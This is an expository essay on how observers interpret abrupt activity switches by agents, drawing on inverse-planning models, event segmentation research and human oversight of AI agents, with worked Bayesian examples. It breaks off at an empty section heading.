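# Why abrupt switches of activity make AI agents look erratic

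## The problem and the terms it needs

People who watch an agent at work try to figure out its goal, whether the agent is a pedestrian, a delivery robot or a program that edits files. They usually manage this without noticing. It becomes harder when the agent abruptly switches from one activity to another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with the everyday question of why a woman walking along a street would pause, turn round and run back the way she came.

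Baker and colleagues, who study how people infer goals from movement, offer three explanations for a pedestrian who suddenly turns round. She may have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along. A robot that turns round could also be malfunctioning. Onlookers might fairly naturally guess that first, whereas few would start by suspecting that a pedestrian was having a seizure.

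### Four readings of one switch

At the moment of the turn all four readings fit what the onlooker has seen. They part ways over what should happen next.

If the woman was on an errand, the letter was a subgoal, meaning an aim completed on the way to a further goal. She hasn't abandoned anything and has no reason to come back. An onlooker could check this explanation by looking for a mailbox.

When someone out walking changes her mind and turns around, her first goal goes unmet, perhaps permanently. She may have an excellent reason (she left the stove on) or a trivial one (it looks like rain), but the turn looks the same to an observer.

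If she turned through carelessness, her goal has not changed. The turn is then noise, meaning that it departs from the best action without serving any goal, and the onlooker should expect her to correct herself and head back up the street.

A fault is a breakdown of the agent, not a choice it made. Once an onlooker decides there is a fault, the agent's goals no longer help much in predicting its next move. Knowing how the machine works helps more, but most people don't know this. According to *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of how people respond when a robot fails during a turn-taking game, users must often infer the cause of a failure from the behaviour they can see, their expectations and common stories about robots. The study also distinguishes technical failures, such as hardware malfunctions or software errors, from interaction failures, which come from ambiguities in how the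 robot engages with people or its surroundings. For example, if a robot mistakes a friendly wave for a command and drives off, the person who waved may well think it has a broken part even though it doesn't.

An abrupt switch can also be both a choice and a fault. Suppose a robot leaves its work and drives to the charger because its defective battery gauge shows a low charge. The robot has made a sound decision based on a faulty reading.

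### Agents, actions, goals and activities

An agent is anything that chooses what to do next and does it, in response to what it senses or what someone tells it. A cook and a robot vacuum cleaner are both agents. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. It might, for example, book a train ticket on a website.

An action is one thing that an agent does. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, says that people ordinarily think of an action as having three parts: the circumstances that make it possible, the act itself, and the changes it brings about. When a person posts a letter, the circumstances are that she has a letter and can reach a mailbox, the act is pushing the letter through the slot, and the change is that the letter is now inside. Miller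 also reports a classification by the psychologist Bertram Malle in which "actions" are intentional, while visible things that people do unintentionally, such as sneezing, are "mere behaviours". This distinction is sensible for people, but for machines it is safer to let "action" cover both, because people watching a robot often disagree about whether it meant to turn.

Baker and colleagues define a goal, in its most basic sense, as the objective of bringing about a particular state of the environment, such as the letter being in the mailbox. They consider this too rigid for the goals that people attribute to one another, so they add goals that change over time and goals that contain subgoals. Miller defines a goal as the end to which a means contributes, and an intention as a short-term goal that someone adopts for the sake of that end. For example, the woman values walking to the mailbox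 only because it gets the letter to her sister.

Observers attribute goals to machines without first settling whether machines have goals in the full sense. Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and will therefore expect explanations of them in the same terms as explanations of people. The remaining definitions do not depend on whether the agent really has goals, because they concern what a person takes the agent to be doing.

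An activity is a stretch of actions that an observer takes to serve one goal. Chopping onions, boiling water and tasting the sauce make up the activity of cooking dinner. A switch is a visible change from one activity to another, as when the cook stops halfway through chopping an onion and walks into the garden.

Suppose a cook leaves an onion and goes out to the garden for parsley. Her husband, who knows the recipe, sees one activity, because the parsley is for dinner. A guest who doesn't know the recipe sees two, and may wonder why she left the onion. Whether a switch has happened therefore depends on the observer as well as the agent. Two people can watch the same ten minutes and disagree about how many switches there were, even if neither missed anything.

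An observer is a person who sees the agent's actions but not its internal workings. A neighbour at a window is an observer of the car outside, and a user watching a cursor move across the screen is an observer of the program that moves it. An engineer who can also see the program's internal state is not an observer in this sense, and can sometimes quickly find out what the user could only guess.

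### Looking incoherent and being incoherent

Perceived incoherence is an observer's judgement that an agent's successive activities do not belong together, whether or not they do. An agent is internally incoherent when nothing in the process that produced its second activity sensibly connects that activity to the first. The connection could be a finished subgoal, new information or the discovery of a better option. For example, a woman who runs home because she remembers that she left the stove on is internally coherent, even though she may look strange to an observer.

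Social attribution, the psychology of how people explain behaviour, mostly concerns the first of these. Miller describes it as a matter of perception, since it deals with how people explain the behaviour of others and not with what actually caused it. An agent can therefore do everything right and still not make sense to its audience, which is why Sengers, in *Designing Comprehensible Agents*, calls for agents that are comprehensible as well as correct.

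An agent may or may not be coherent, and may or may not look coherent, which gives four cases. In the easiest case, it is coherent and looks it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner leaves a carpet half done, drives to a charging dock in plain view, and an hour later resumes where it stopped. Anyone who can see the dock understands why it stopped.

An agent can behave coherently and still look broken, as Waymo's self-driving cars did in San Francisco in the autumn of 2021. Residents of a dead-end stretch of 15th Avenue noticed the cars entering their street, turning round and leaving again. One resident counted up to 50 on some days and said that they came every five minutes; another thought that it had been going on for six to eight weeks or more. CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* said the cars appeared "completely baffled" as they made their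 multi-point turns. Each car had a human driver on board for emergencies, but when neighbours questioned these drivers, they learned only that the car was programmed and the drivers were doing their job. In NPR's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021), a Waymo spokesperson explained that the cars were obeying the rules of the road. Signs on nearby Lake Street marked it as a "Slow Street", which the city discourages drivers from using as a through route, so a car going north on that part of 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn.

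This explanation is Waymo's own. It accounts for the U-turn but not for why the company sent so many cars up 15th Avenue, which is what the neighbours most wanted to know. Still, if Waymo's account of the signs is right, the U-turn had the clearest reason of anything the cars did, even though it looked the most like confusion.

An agent can also be incoherent and look it. For example, a warehouse robot whose estimate of its position keeps jumping might set off towards a shelf, veer to a wall, stop, and return to where it began. A worker who concludes that the robot is lost is right, and can get help.

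The remaining combination is an agent whose behaviour looks purposeful but isn't. For example, a display robot in a shop might play gestures from a shuffled list. It turns to the door, then to a shelf, then bends down. A customer takes it to be greeting a visitor, checking the stock and looking for something on the floor, but no goal links the gestures.

A famous case from chess is similar, though it involves a single move instead of a sequence. In the 2015 radio essay *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Boyd recounts how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made a bizarre move near the end of its first game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue soon lost that game, and Kasparov spent the evening trying to understand the move. He considered whether the computer had thrown a lost game to confuse him or was luring him into overconfidence. With the help of his own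 chess computer, he eventually decided that Deep Blue had been tempting him into a long losing line, and that the apparent blunder showed how far ahead it could think. Its designers later disclosed that a bug had caused the move. Kasparov did not win another game in the match. Boyd relays the writer Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, but concedes that nobody can know exactly how it affected his play.

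Kasparov was about as expert as an observer of chess could be, and the move still looked senseless to him at first. He then reasoned his way to a purpose for it. Careful thought can make a move seem coherent even when there is no purpose behind it, as long as the observer already believes that the agent is clever.

### What a supervisor does with the judgement

Someone responsible for an agent has to act on their interpretation of its behaviour. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes arrangements in which a person reviews and steers a computer-using agent while it runs, such as OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent whose users could take over the controls. Broadly, a supervisor who sees an unexpected switch can wait, ask, correct the agent or stop it. A supervisor who thinks the agent has finished an errand will wait. If the agent seems to have changed its mind, asking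 is sensible, particularly when somebody still needs the first job done. An apparently careless slip needs correcting if it matters, and a suspected fault is a reason to stop the agent before it goes any further.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, treats spotting problem behaviour as a signal detection task. The overseer gathers evidence from cues until there is enough to justify stepping in, and can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against an agent that was working properly, which is more likely when a coherent agent looks broken. A miss is a fault that the overseer lets pass, which is more likely when an incoherent agent looks sensible.

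A false alarm wastes the agent's work so far and can leave things worse than if the agent had finished or never started, as when someone halts a program halfway through moving a set of files. A miss lets the damage grow for as long as the fault continues.

A little arithmetic shows how the two prices trade off. Let *p* be the probability, in the supervisor's judgement, that the switch came from a fault. Let *F* be the cost of stopping a sound agent and *M* the cost of letting a faulty one continue, and ignore the cost of getting it right. Stopping is the better bet when

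*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless stop wastes 10 minutes and an unnoticed fault wastes 90, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), so the supervisor should stop the agent whenever a fault is more than 10% likely. If each error wastes 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. So if two supervisors see the same switch and think a fault equally likely, one can be right to stop the agent and the other right to let it continue.

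The value of *p* depends on how often odd-looking switches turn out to be faults. If one in twenty does, a supervisor with no other information should put *p* at 5% and let the agent carry on, even though a missed fault does more harm than a needless stop, as described above. Stopping the agent every time would mean nineteen false alarms for each fault caught. Asking is most useful here, because a quick question can raise or lower *p* a lot before anyone stops the agent.

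Misreadings also do slower harm. Miller notes, from the literature on artificial intelligence, that users lose trust when they cannot understand traces of an agent's behaviour or decisions. Even a good switch can therefore reduce trust. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, judged that robot design did not yet let untrained users manage "faulty or unexpected behavior" effectively. To these users, faulty behaviour and merely unexpected behaviour can look like the same problem.

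People seem to make this judgement rarely while an agent is running. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found that they rarely monitored agents live, which would involve checking that the agent is on track, is not stuck in a loop, and keeps to the plan. The study's tentative explanation is that the developers handed over small, simple tasks that finished quickly, so a glance or a review of the result seemed enough. That explanation would be weaker for longer tasks. Reviewing only the result can also miss problems, because flawed output often looks complete and plausible, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out. A developer who reads only the final answer will not see a senseless switch halfway through the run, and the answer may give no hint of it.

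## How observers notice that an activity has changed

An observer has to notice a switch before she can judge it. She sees continuous movement with no marked divisions, so she has to divide it into activities herself. Psychologists use the term "event boundary" for the moment when an observer takes one activity to end and another to begin.

### Recording where people divide behaviour

The standard way to study event boundaries dates from 1973. Newtson (1977) describes his procedure in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*. People watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and another has begun. The experimenter may ask them to mark the largest or smallest units that seem natural, but otherwise leaves the choice to them.

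Viewers who can press at any time to mark a change of activity mostly press at the same moments. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) describes people as remarkably consistent, both with one another and with themselves on a second viewing.

Newtson used the button to test how an unexpected action affects observers. He had people watch one of two videotapes of an actor assembling a model of a molecule, one of which included 30 seconds of unexpected behaviour. People who saw that tape divided what came afterwards into smaller units than people who saw the ordinary tape. Newtson had predicted this, reasoning that puzzled observers look more closely to find out what is going on.

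The size of the units may also affect what observers conclude about the agent. In another experiment, Newtson told some viewers to mark the smallest units and others the largest. Those who marked small units were more confident in their judgements of the actor and more inclined to explain his behaviour by his character. So an odd switch might make an observer look more closely, which might lead her to blame the agent rather than its circumstances. The second step is uncertain, because *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) cites one later study that found the same link between small units and judgements of character, and another that didn't.

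### Event segmentation theory

Zacks and his co-authors also set out event segmentation theory, the leading explanation of why people place boundaries where they do. According to the theory, observers constantly predict what they will see next and check their predictions against what happens.

An observer starts with a working model of the current activity, which the theory calls an event model. She builds it from what she can see and what she already knows about how such activities usually go, including what people who do them are trying to achieve. She uses the model to predict the next few moments. The gap between her prediction and what happens is the prediction error.

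While an observer's prediction error stays low, she keeps her current model of the activity and lets in little new detail. The model therefore stays stable when someone walks briefly in front of the agent. When the error rises sharply, she discards the model and for a short time takes in much more of the scene, which she uses to build a new one. The error then falls and the new model settles. She experiences the stable stretches as activities and the brief replacement as a boundary between them. All this happens without deliberate effort.

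Zacks and colleagues give the example of a man washing dishes. After he has scraped two plates, an observer can reasonably expect him to scrape a third, because his movements have settled into a pattern, scraping one plate usually leads to scraping another, and he seems to want them all done. After the last plate, this knowledge no longer helps her, so her predictions get worse and she replaces her model of what he is doing.

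The same behaviour can surprise one observer and not another, because they know different things. Baseball fans expect all the players to run off the field at the end of an inning, but someone at their first game may not. Movement also affects when observers notice a change. In a study with animated shapes, viewers tended to mark boundaries where a shape stopped, turned or changed speed. An observer may therefore see a boundary when a robot turns sharply, before they know where it is going.

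### Predicting five seconds ahead

If the theory is right, people should find it harder to predict what happens next across a boundary between activities than within one activity. Zacks, Kurby and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Prediction Error Associated with the Perceptual Segmentation of Naturalistic Events*, using five films of everyday jobs, such as washing a car and putting up a tent, that lasted between four and just over seven minutes each. An earlier group of viewers had pressed a button to mark the largest meaningful units in each film. The researchers used these presses to pick 20 points where many people had marked a boundary and 20 where almost nobody had. On average, 59% of the earlier viewers had pressed the button within a five-second window around each point in the first set, compared with 1% in the second.

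The researchers then stopped the films 2.5 seconds before each of these points and asked new viewers what would be on the screen five seconds later. In the first experiment, 52 people chose between the actual upcoming frame and one from a similar film with the same actor in the same setting. They chose more slowly and less accurately when the five seconds crossed a boundary. In a second experiment, 24 people saw a single picture and said whether it was coming, and they also did worse across boundaries. Another 24 rated how well they could predict before they saw any pictures, and they were less confident when a boundary was near. A final 25 made the choices in a brain scanner and were again slower and less accurate across boundaries.

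A boundary made the next few seconds harder to predict, and this effect on accuracy was reliable. The statistic *t* is the average difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are usually hard to attribute to chance. In the experiments where people chose between two pictures, *t* was at least 6.68 in comparisons across people and at least 2.84 across the 40 stopping points. Even so, viewers rarely picked the wrong picture.

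### Error or uncertainty?

The confidence ratings are a problem for the theory. Viewers became less confident 2.5 seconds before the boundary, when nothing had yet contradicted their predictions. This fits a rival account, in which the observer replaces her model when she becomes uncertain about what it predicts, even if no prediction has failed. Because she doesn't have to wait for something unexpected to happen, as she would if error were the trigger, she has time to look for clues about what comes next.

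The two accounts are hard to tell apart because people who are unsure are also more often wrong. Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues separated them with computer models in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (2024). They trained the models on 18 hours of recordings of people doing things like making breakfast, and had them predict the scene a third of a second ahead. One version checked whether to replace its model of the activity when its prediction error passed a threshold, and the other when its uncertainty did. The researchers measured uncertainty by having the network make 32 predictions, each with some of its connections randomly switched off, and calculating how widely the predictions varied.

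The researchers adjusted both versions to produce about as many boundaries as people do, but gave neither version feedback about where people place them. On new recordings, the uncertainty version scored 0.46 for agreement with human viewers and the error version scored 0.32, so neither was close to matching people. The uncertainty version still did better when the researchers gave both versions the same settings.

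A follow-up suggests that people use both signals. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) used the boundaries from both versions to predict where 30 people had marked boundaries in each of four films. Adding either version to the other improved the prediction, though uncertainty contributed more (*t* = 14.32, against 5.14 for error). Together they explained about 20% of the variation in human boundaries. Even an ideal model could explain only about 36%, because people are not perfectly consistent. Brain scans of 45 other viewers linked the two kinds of boundary to partly different brain regions.

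Recent evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty best predicts where observers see boundaries between events. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025), a study of how people divide up animated maps, cites work by Kumar and colleagues on Bayesian surprise, which measures how abruptly an observer's beliefs change. In that work, Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries better than uncertainty or the improbability of what happened.

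In *Prediction error is out of context*, Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) argue for a third account, in which people divide experience when they move from one stable context to another. To test this, they showed participants a series of pictures, had them judge each by a rule such as whether the object was bigger than a shoebox, and later asked them which of two pictures had come first. People tend to do worse at this when a boundary falls between the two pictures, so the drop in accuracy indicates how strongly the boundary divided their memory.

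Accuracy fell from 70% to 58% when the rule changed and stayed changed for several pictures, but only from 68% to 64% when a single odd picture occasionally interrupted the series. In the last experiment, a counter sometimes showed participants how many pictures remained before the next change. Accuracy fell from 68% to 56% with the counter and from 67% to 56% without it, so warning people about a change did not weaken the boundary. However, the unannounced changes came every five to seven pictures, so participants may have half expected them. Remembering a list of pictures also differs greatly from watching an agent work.

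### A finished job and an interrupted one

Suppose a robot is laying a table for four. It has been putting out forks, and an observer knows how many guests are coming.

After the second fork, she is nearly sure what comes next. Say she thinks there is a 97% chance of a third fork, a 2% chance that the robot will pause to straighten something, and a 1% chance that it will leave the room. After the fourth fork, she expects a change but doesn't know which. She now thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot will fetch knives, a 30% chance that it will fetch glasses, and a 20% chance that it will leave the room.

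A common measure of how surprising an outcome is, in units called bits, is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the observer gave it. Her uncertainty beforehand is the average surprise she should expect, weighting each outcome by its probability. The robot now leaves the room:

| When the robot leaves | Her uncertainty just before | Her surprise when it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth fork | 1.5 bits | 2.3 bits |
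| After the second fork | 0.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any observer who expects the robot to finish the forks. After the fourth fork she is already uncertain what the robot will do next, so she is looking for clues and ready to replace her model. If the robot switches abruptly in mid-activity, after the second fork, she is still confident in her model and notices the change only when her prediction turns out to be wrong.

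The modelling results may apply only partly to erratic-looking agents, because the actors in the 2024 recordings each worked through a script of six or seven actions and presumably finished most of them. The success of the uncertainty version may therefore be evidence of how people notice that a job is done, but much weaker evidence of how they notice that an agent has abandoned one.

Some direct evidence that interruptions are more surprising than completions comes from infants. Zacks and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants aged 10 to 11 months repeatedly watched a film of an everyday activity, then saw a version with a pause in it. The infants looked longer when the pause interrupted an action than when it came just after the actor had achieved a goal, as the experimenters had predicted they would if they found the interruption more surprising.

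Adults mark boundaries at both expected and unexpected changes, but *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (2024) reports that their brain activity diverges within 250 to 450 milliseconds, depending on whether they have learned to expect the boundary or it is new to them. The observer in the doorway would probably notice the robot leaving in either case. If it leaves after the fourth fork, she only has to work out what it will do next, but if it leaves after the second, she also has to explain why two places have no fork.

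### Activities within activities

People can divide the same behaviour into large or small units. The robot puts down a fork, which is part of setting out the forks, which is part of laying the table, which is part of getting ready for dinner. Newtson describes a 1963 experiment in which Dickman gave people cards describing the small actions in a film and asked them to group the cards into "happenings". They agreed closely about some divisions and poorly about others. Much of the disagreement arose because some people grouped the actions by larger goals and others by subgoals.

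According to event segmentation theory, observers keep several models at once, covering timescales from a few seconds to tens of minutes. A small, brief rise in prediction error is enough to replace a short-term model, but a longer-term model is replaced only when the error is larger and lasts longer. To support this, Zacks and his co-authors cite studies in which people watched the same film more than once, marking large units of activity on one viewing and small units on another. The boundaries of the large units tended to fall close to boundaries of small ones, as expected if the small units fit inside the large.

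This offers another explanation of Newtson's molecule experiment. Viewers who saw the unexpected action may have lost track of the larger activity. They could still follow what the actor's hands were doing from moment to moment, so they marked small units.

The same switch can therefore be a minor step at one level and a break at another. If the robot leaves after placing the fourth fork and comes back with knives, the observer marks the end of the forks but still sees the robot as laying the table. If it leaves after the second fork because its tray held only two, she is surprised. But if it returns within seconds with more forks, she can soon predict what happens at the table again, and she can keep her model of the larger activity.

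Suppose a robot that is laying a table leaves after placing the second fork and starts vacuuming the hall. For the first few seconds, it looks exactly as if it is going for more forks. As the vacuuming continues, an observer's predictions about the table keep failing, until she stops believing that the robot is laying it. She may still see both tasks as one activity, preparing the house, if she knows that guests are coming and the hall is dirty.

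## How observers infer a goal, and what a switch does to the inference

An observer who notices that an agent has switched activities still has to infer its goal. The agent's actions rarely identify the goal, because the same few steps could serve many different ones. Researchers often model how people choose among the possible goals as inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

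### Inverse planning

An observer infers a goal by reversing the process of planning, working back from an agent's actions to the goal they would achieve. Baker and colleagues build on a principle that philosophers and psychologists had proposed informally, that people expect agents to pursue their desires efficiently given their beliefs about the world. Babies seem to expect something similar. In experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, infants of 6 to 12 months watched simple shapes move towards a goal and expected them to keep taking the most efficient route when the surroundings changed.

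The observer combines two things. One is the prior, meaning how likely she thought each goal was before the agent moved. The other is the likelihood, meaning how probable the agent's actions would be if it had that goal. Bayes' rule joins them:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". She multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

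Suppose a woman leaves her office at noon, and a colleague thinks there is an 80% chance she is going to the café and a 20% chance she is going to the bank. She turns left. Someone going to the bank would turn left 90% of the time, and someone going to the café only 10%. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of a left turn gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the café and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the bank, so the colleague should now think the bank is 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 69% likely.

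To use the rule, an observer needs some idea of how an agent with a given goal would behave. Baker and colleagues assume that every action has a cost and that the agent wants to keep the total cost of reaching its goal low. In their mazes, a step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, so the agent has a reason to keep moving until it reaches its goal, where the costs stop. The value of an action, *Q*, is minus the total cost the agent can expect from taking that action and then continuing to its goal.

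If an observer assumed that agents always take the best action, a single wrong step would completely rule out the agent's true goal. The model therefore has the agent choose better actions more often, but not always. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier conference paper, give the formula, which mathematicians call a softmax:

P(action | goal) = exp(*β* × *Q*(action)) / the sum of exp(*β* × *Q*) over all available actions

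The parameter *β* (beta) sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. At zero, it chooses among all its actions at random. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent takes the better one 62% of the time when *β* is 0.5, 88% when it is 2, and 99% when it is 5. The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, so an agent is much more likely to take a slightly longer path than to walk in the opposite direction.

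The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided that the goal stays the same.

### What an observer can assume about goals

The account so far leaves open which kinds of goal the observer considers. In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues compare three sets of assumptions about them and a simple rule of thumb, each of which fits a different interpretation of a switch.

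In the fixed-goal model (M1), the agent heads for one place until it gets there. Under this model a sudden turn can only be noise, so an observer who thinks this way would conclude that the woman who turns round in the street is careless, with a low *β*.

In the changing-goals model (M2), the agent may adopt a new goal after each action, with probability *γ* (gamma). The observer gives old and new actions nearly equal weight when *γ* is close to zero, but relies only on the latest ones when it is high.

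In the subgoal model (M3), there is a probability *κ* (kappa) that the agent intends to pass through a particular place on the way to its final goal. An observer who reasons this way could explain the woman's turn by supposing that she had a letter to post.

Under the rule of thumb (H), an observer judges the goal from the last move alone, taking it to be whatever the agent moved towards. Every change of heading then counts as a new goal. Baker and colleagues treat H as the extreme case of changing goals, in which the agent may pick a new goal after every action.

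None of the four can properly represent a fault. The closest approximation is an agent with a *β* of zero, which moves at random.

The changing-goals model needs a little more mathematics, because the observer has to keep track of what the agent wants now. In the 2007 version, the agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − *γ*, and the remaining probability is shared equally among the other goals. The observer updates her beliefs after each action:

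P(goal now | all actions) ∝ P(latest action | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal | earlier actions)

The sum (Σ) runs over every goal the agent might have had a moment ago. The observer takes her earlier beliefs, moves some probability to the other goals in case the agent has switched, and then weighs each goal by how well it fits the latest action. Because she is never completely sure that the agent will keep its goal, she can revise her beliefs quickly.

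### An agent on a line

A small example shows how much these assumptions matter. An agent stands on a line with goal A far to its right and goal B equally far to its left. It can only step left or right, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the observer starts out thinking A and B are equally likely.

A step in the wrong direction makes the agent's route 2 steps longer than a step in the right one would, because the agent has to take the step and then undo it. With a *β* of 2, the agent steps towards its goal with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982, and away from it with probability 0.018.

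The agent now goes right three times and then left twice. The table gives the probability of goal B after each step, for an observer who assumes a fixed goal, one who allows a 10% chance per step that the agent swaps goals, and one who looks only at the last move.

| Step | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Right | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
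| Right | 0.0006% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Left | 0.03% | 86% | 98% |
| Left | 1.8% | 99.5% | 98% |

After the first step left, the fixed-goal observer still gives A a probability of 99.97%. She has seen three steps towards A and one towards B, a net of two towards A, and each net step multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 55. She treats the step left as a mistake, and would need to see two more steps left to return to even odds.

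The observer who allows for changes of mind reacts at once. Just before the step left, she thinks there is about a 10% chance that the agent wants B, nearly all of it because the agent may have just switched goals. A step left has a probability of 0.982 if the agent wants B and 0.018 if it still wants A. Multiplying each probability by the chance she gave that goal before the step yields 0.0998 for B and 0.0162 for A, which makes B 86% likely.

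The observer may also wonder whether the agent has any goal at all. Suppose the alternative is a device that flips a coin at each step, so that every six-step path has a probability of 1/64, or 0.0156. She can compare this with the probability of the path under each assumption about goals:

| Path | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rights, then three lefts | 0.0000055 | 0.031 | 0.0156 |
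| Right and left in strict alternation | 0.0000055 | 0.000073 | 0.0156 |

A changing goal explains the path with one turn about twice as well as coin-flipping does. Coin-flipping explains the alternating path about 213 times better, because a changing goal would require the agent to switch goals or make a mistake at nearly every step.

If the observer initially saw a 5% chance that the agent was a random device, she should lower this to about 3% after the path with one turn and raise it to about 92% after the alternating path. One clean switch is therefore slight evidence that the agent is not a random device, even though it ends up where it started.

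An observer who assumes a fixed goal, by contrast, would find the two paths equally improbable, because she only counts how many steps went each way. Starting from the same 5%, she would end up 99% sure in both cases that the agent was a random device. So an agent that changes its goal once, perhaps for a good reason, can look broken to someone who doesn't expect the change.

### Three experiments with aliens in mazes

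Baker and colleagues tested which assumptions people make by showing them short animations of a circle moving through a maze. They told viewers that the circles were intelligent aliens. Each circle left a trail, so viewers didn't have to remember where it had been.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of an alien moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, extended up from the bottom edge. Each animation stopped before the alien reached its goal, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

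In the second experiment, a different 16 people saw an alien's path up to the last stopping point that the first group had seen, then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on the way. There were 95 of these animations.

In the third experiment, 23 participants predicted the routes aliens would take. For each alien, they saw up to four complete paths to a single visible goal, some of which bent at a particular spot along the way. They then judged whether the same alien, starting from a new place, would take the direct route or one that passed through that spot.

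The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers fitted and tested the models on different samples of the data, so a model with an extra parameter had no unfair advantage.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last move only |
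|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal so far | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the changing-goals model fitted best, with a *β* of 2.0 and a *γ* of 0.25, but its lead over the last-move rule was tiny. In most of the animations the alien walked straight to its goal, so all four models predicted much the same thing. The evidence for changing goals comes mainly from a smaller set of animations in which the alien's recent steps pointed one way and its earlier steps another.

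In one of these, the alien walked round the wall even though there was a gap in it. Its next steps fitted A and B equally well, but viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The last-move rule can't account for this because it ignores the earlier detour. When the alien then stepped clearly towards B, viewers switched to B straight away. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B. The changing-goals model matched viewers' judgements at both points.

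What an agent could have done but didn't is therefore part of the evidence. When the wall had no gap, viewers could not tell from the same detour whether the alien wanted A or B. Similarly, a robot that takes the long way to a storeroom looks odd only to someone who knows there is a shorter way.

The second experiment separates the models more clearly. An observer who assumes one overall goal has to give the same answer for every point on a path, because she has already seen how it ends. People gave different answers for different points, as if they had divided the path into stretches with different goals. The best-fitting *γ* was 0.65, much higher than before, and the best-fitting *β* was only 0.5. People apparently thought these aliens changed goals often and pursued them carelessly. They had been told that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may partly explain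 the result. Baker and colleagues also suggest that looking back is harder, and that the task may have encouraged people to think in terms of changing goals.

In the third experiment, people expected the alien to repeat a detour when it had bent its path at the same spot without needing to. They expected this more strongly when the detour was longer and as they saw more examples. They didn't expect a detour when a wall explained the bend, or when the paths had no bending point in common. The subgoal model fitted these judgements best with a *κ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 5. The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicts the direct route, and the changing-goals model failed because it treats each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicts more arbitrary changes next time.

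How an observer explains a switch matters if they have to work with the agent afterwards. If a courier leaves his route every day to collect parcels from the same shop, a colleague can plan around the detour if she understands the errand, but not if she thinks he keeps changing his mind.

### Why one detour is weak evidence of an errand

An observer who could assume any number of errands could explain every path perfectly by supposing that the agent had one at each turn. Bayes' rule counts against such an explanation because a more elaborate goal has a lower prior probability, since the observer has to spread her prior over all the places where an errand might have been.

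Suppose that an observer watching the agent on the line considers an errand and a change of mind equally likely before she sees it go three steps right and three steps left. If it was on an errand, it could have been going to any of 20 spots first, and then to A or B. Only one of these 40 combinations fits the path well, which is going to the third spot on the right and then heading for B. In that case the agent made no wrong steps, and the path has a probability of 0.982⁶, or about 0.90. Averaged over all 40 combinations, the probability falls to about 0.023. The same path had a probability of 0.031 if the agent changed goals, so a change of mind is slightly more likely.

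The next day, the agent starts in the same place and does exactly the same thing. If it has a regular errand, the second trip is almost fully predictable, so the probability of both trips is still about 0.020. If it changed its mind on each trip, it would have to do so at the same place twice by coincidence, which has a probability of 0.031 × 0.031, or about 0.001. The errand explanation is now favored by about 21 to 1.

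A person who sees an agent make an unexplained switch for the first time may reasonably think it has changed its mind, even if it was running an errand. To recognize the errand, she would need to see it directly or see the switch repeated.

To explain why people assumed changing goals in two experiments and subgoals in the third, Baker and colleagues propose that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in that setting. They calculated, without using people's answers, how well each model accounted for all the animations in each experiment. In all three, the model that accounted for the animations best also best matched people's answers. This fits their proposal, but they made the calculation after the fact and did not test whether people's assumptions change as they watch.

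### Observers who allow for poor planning

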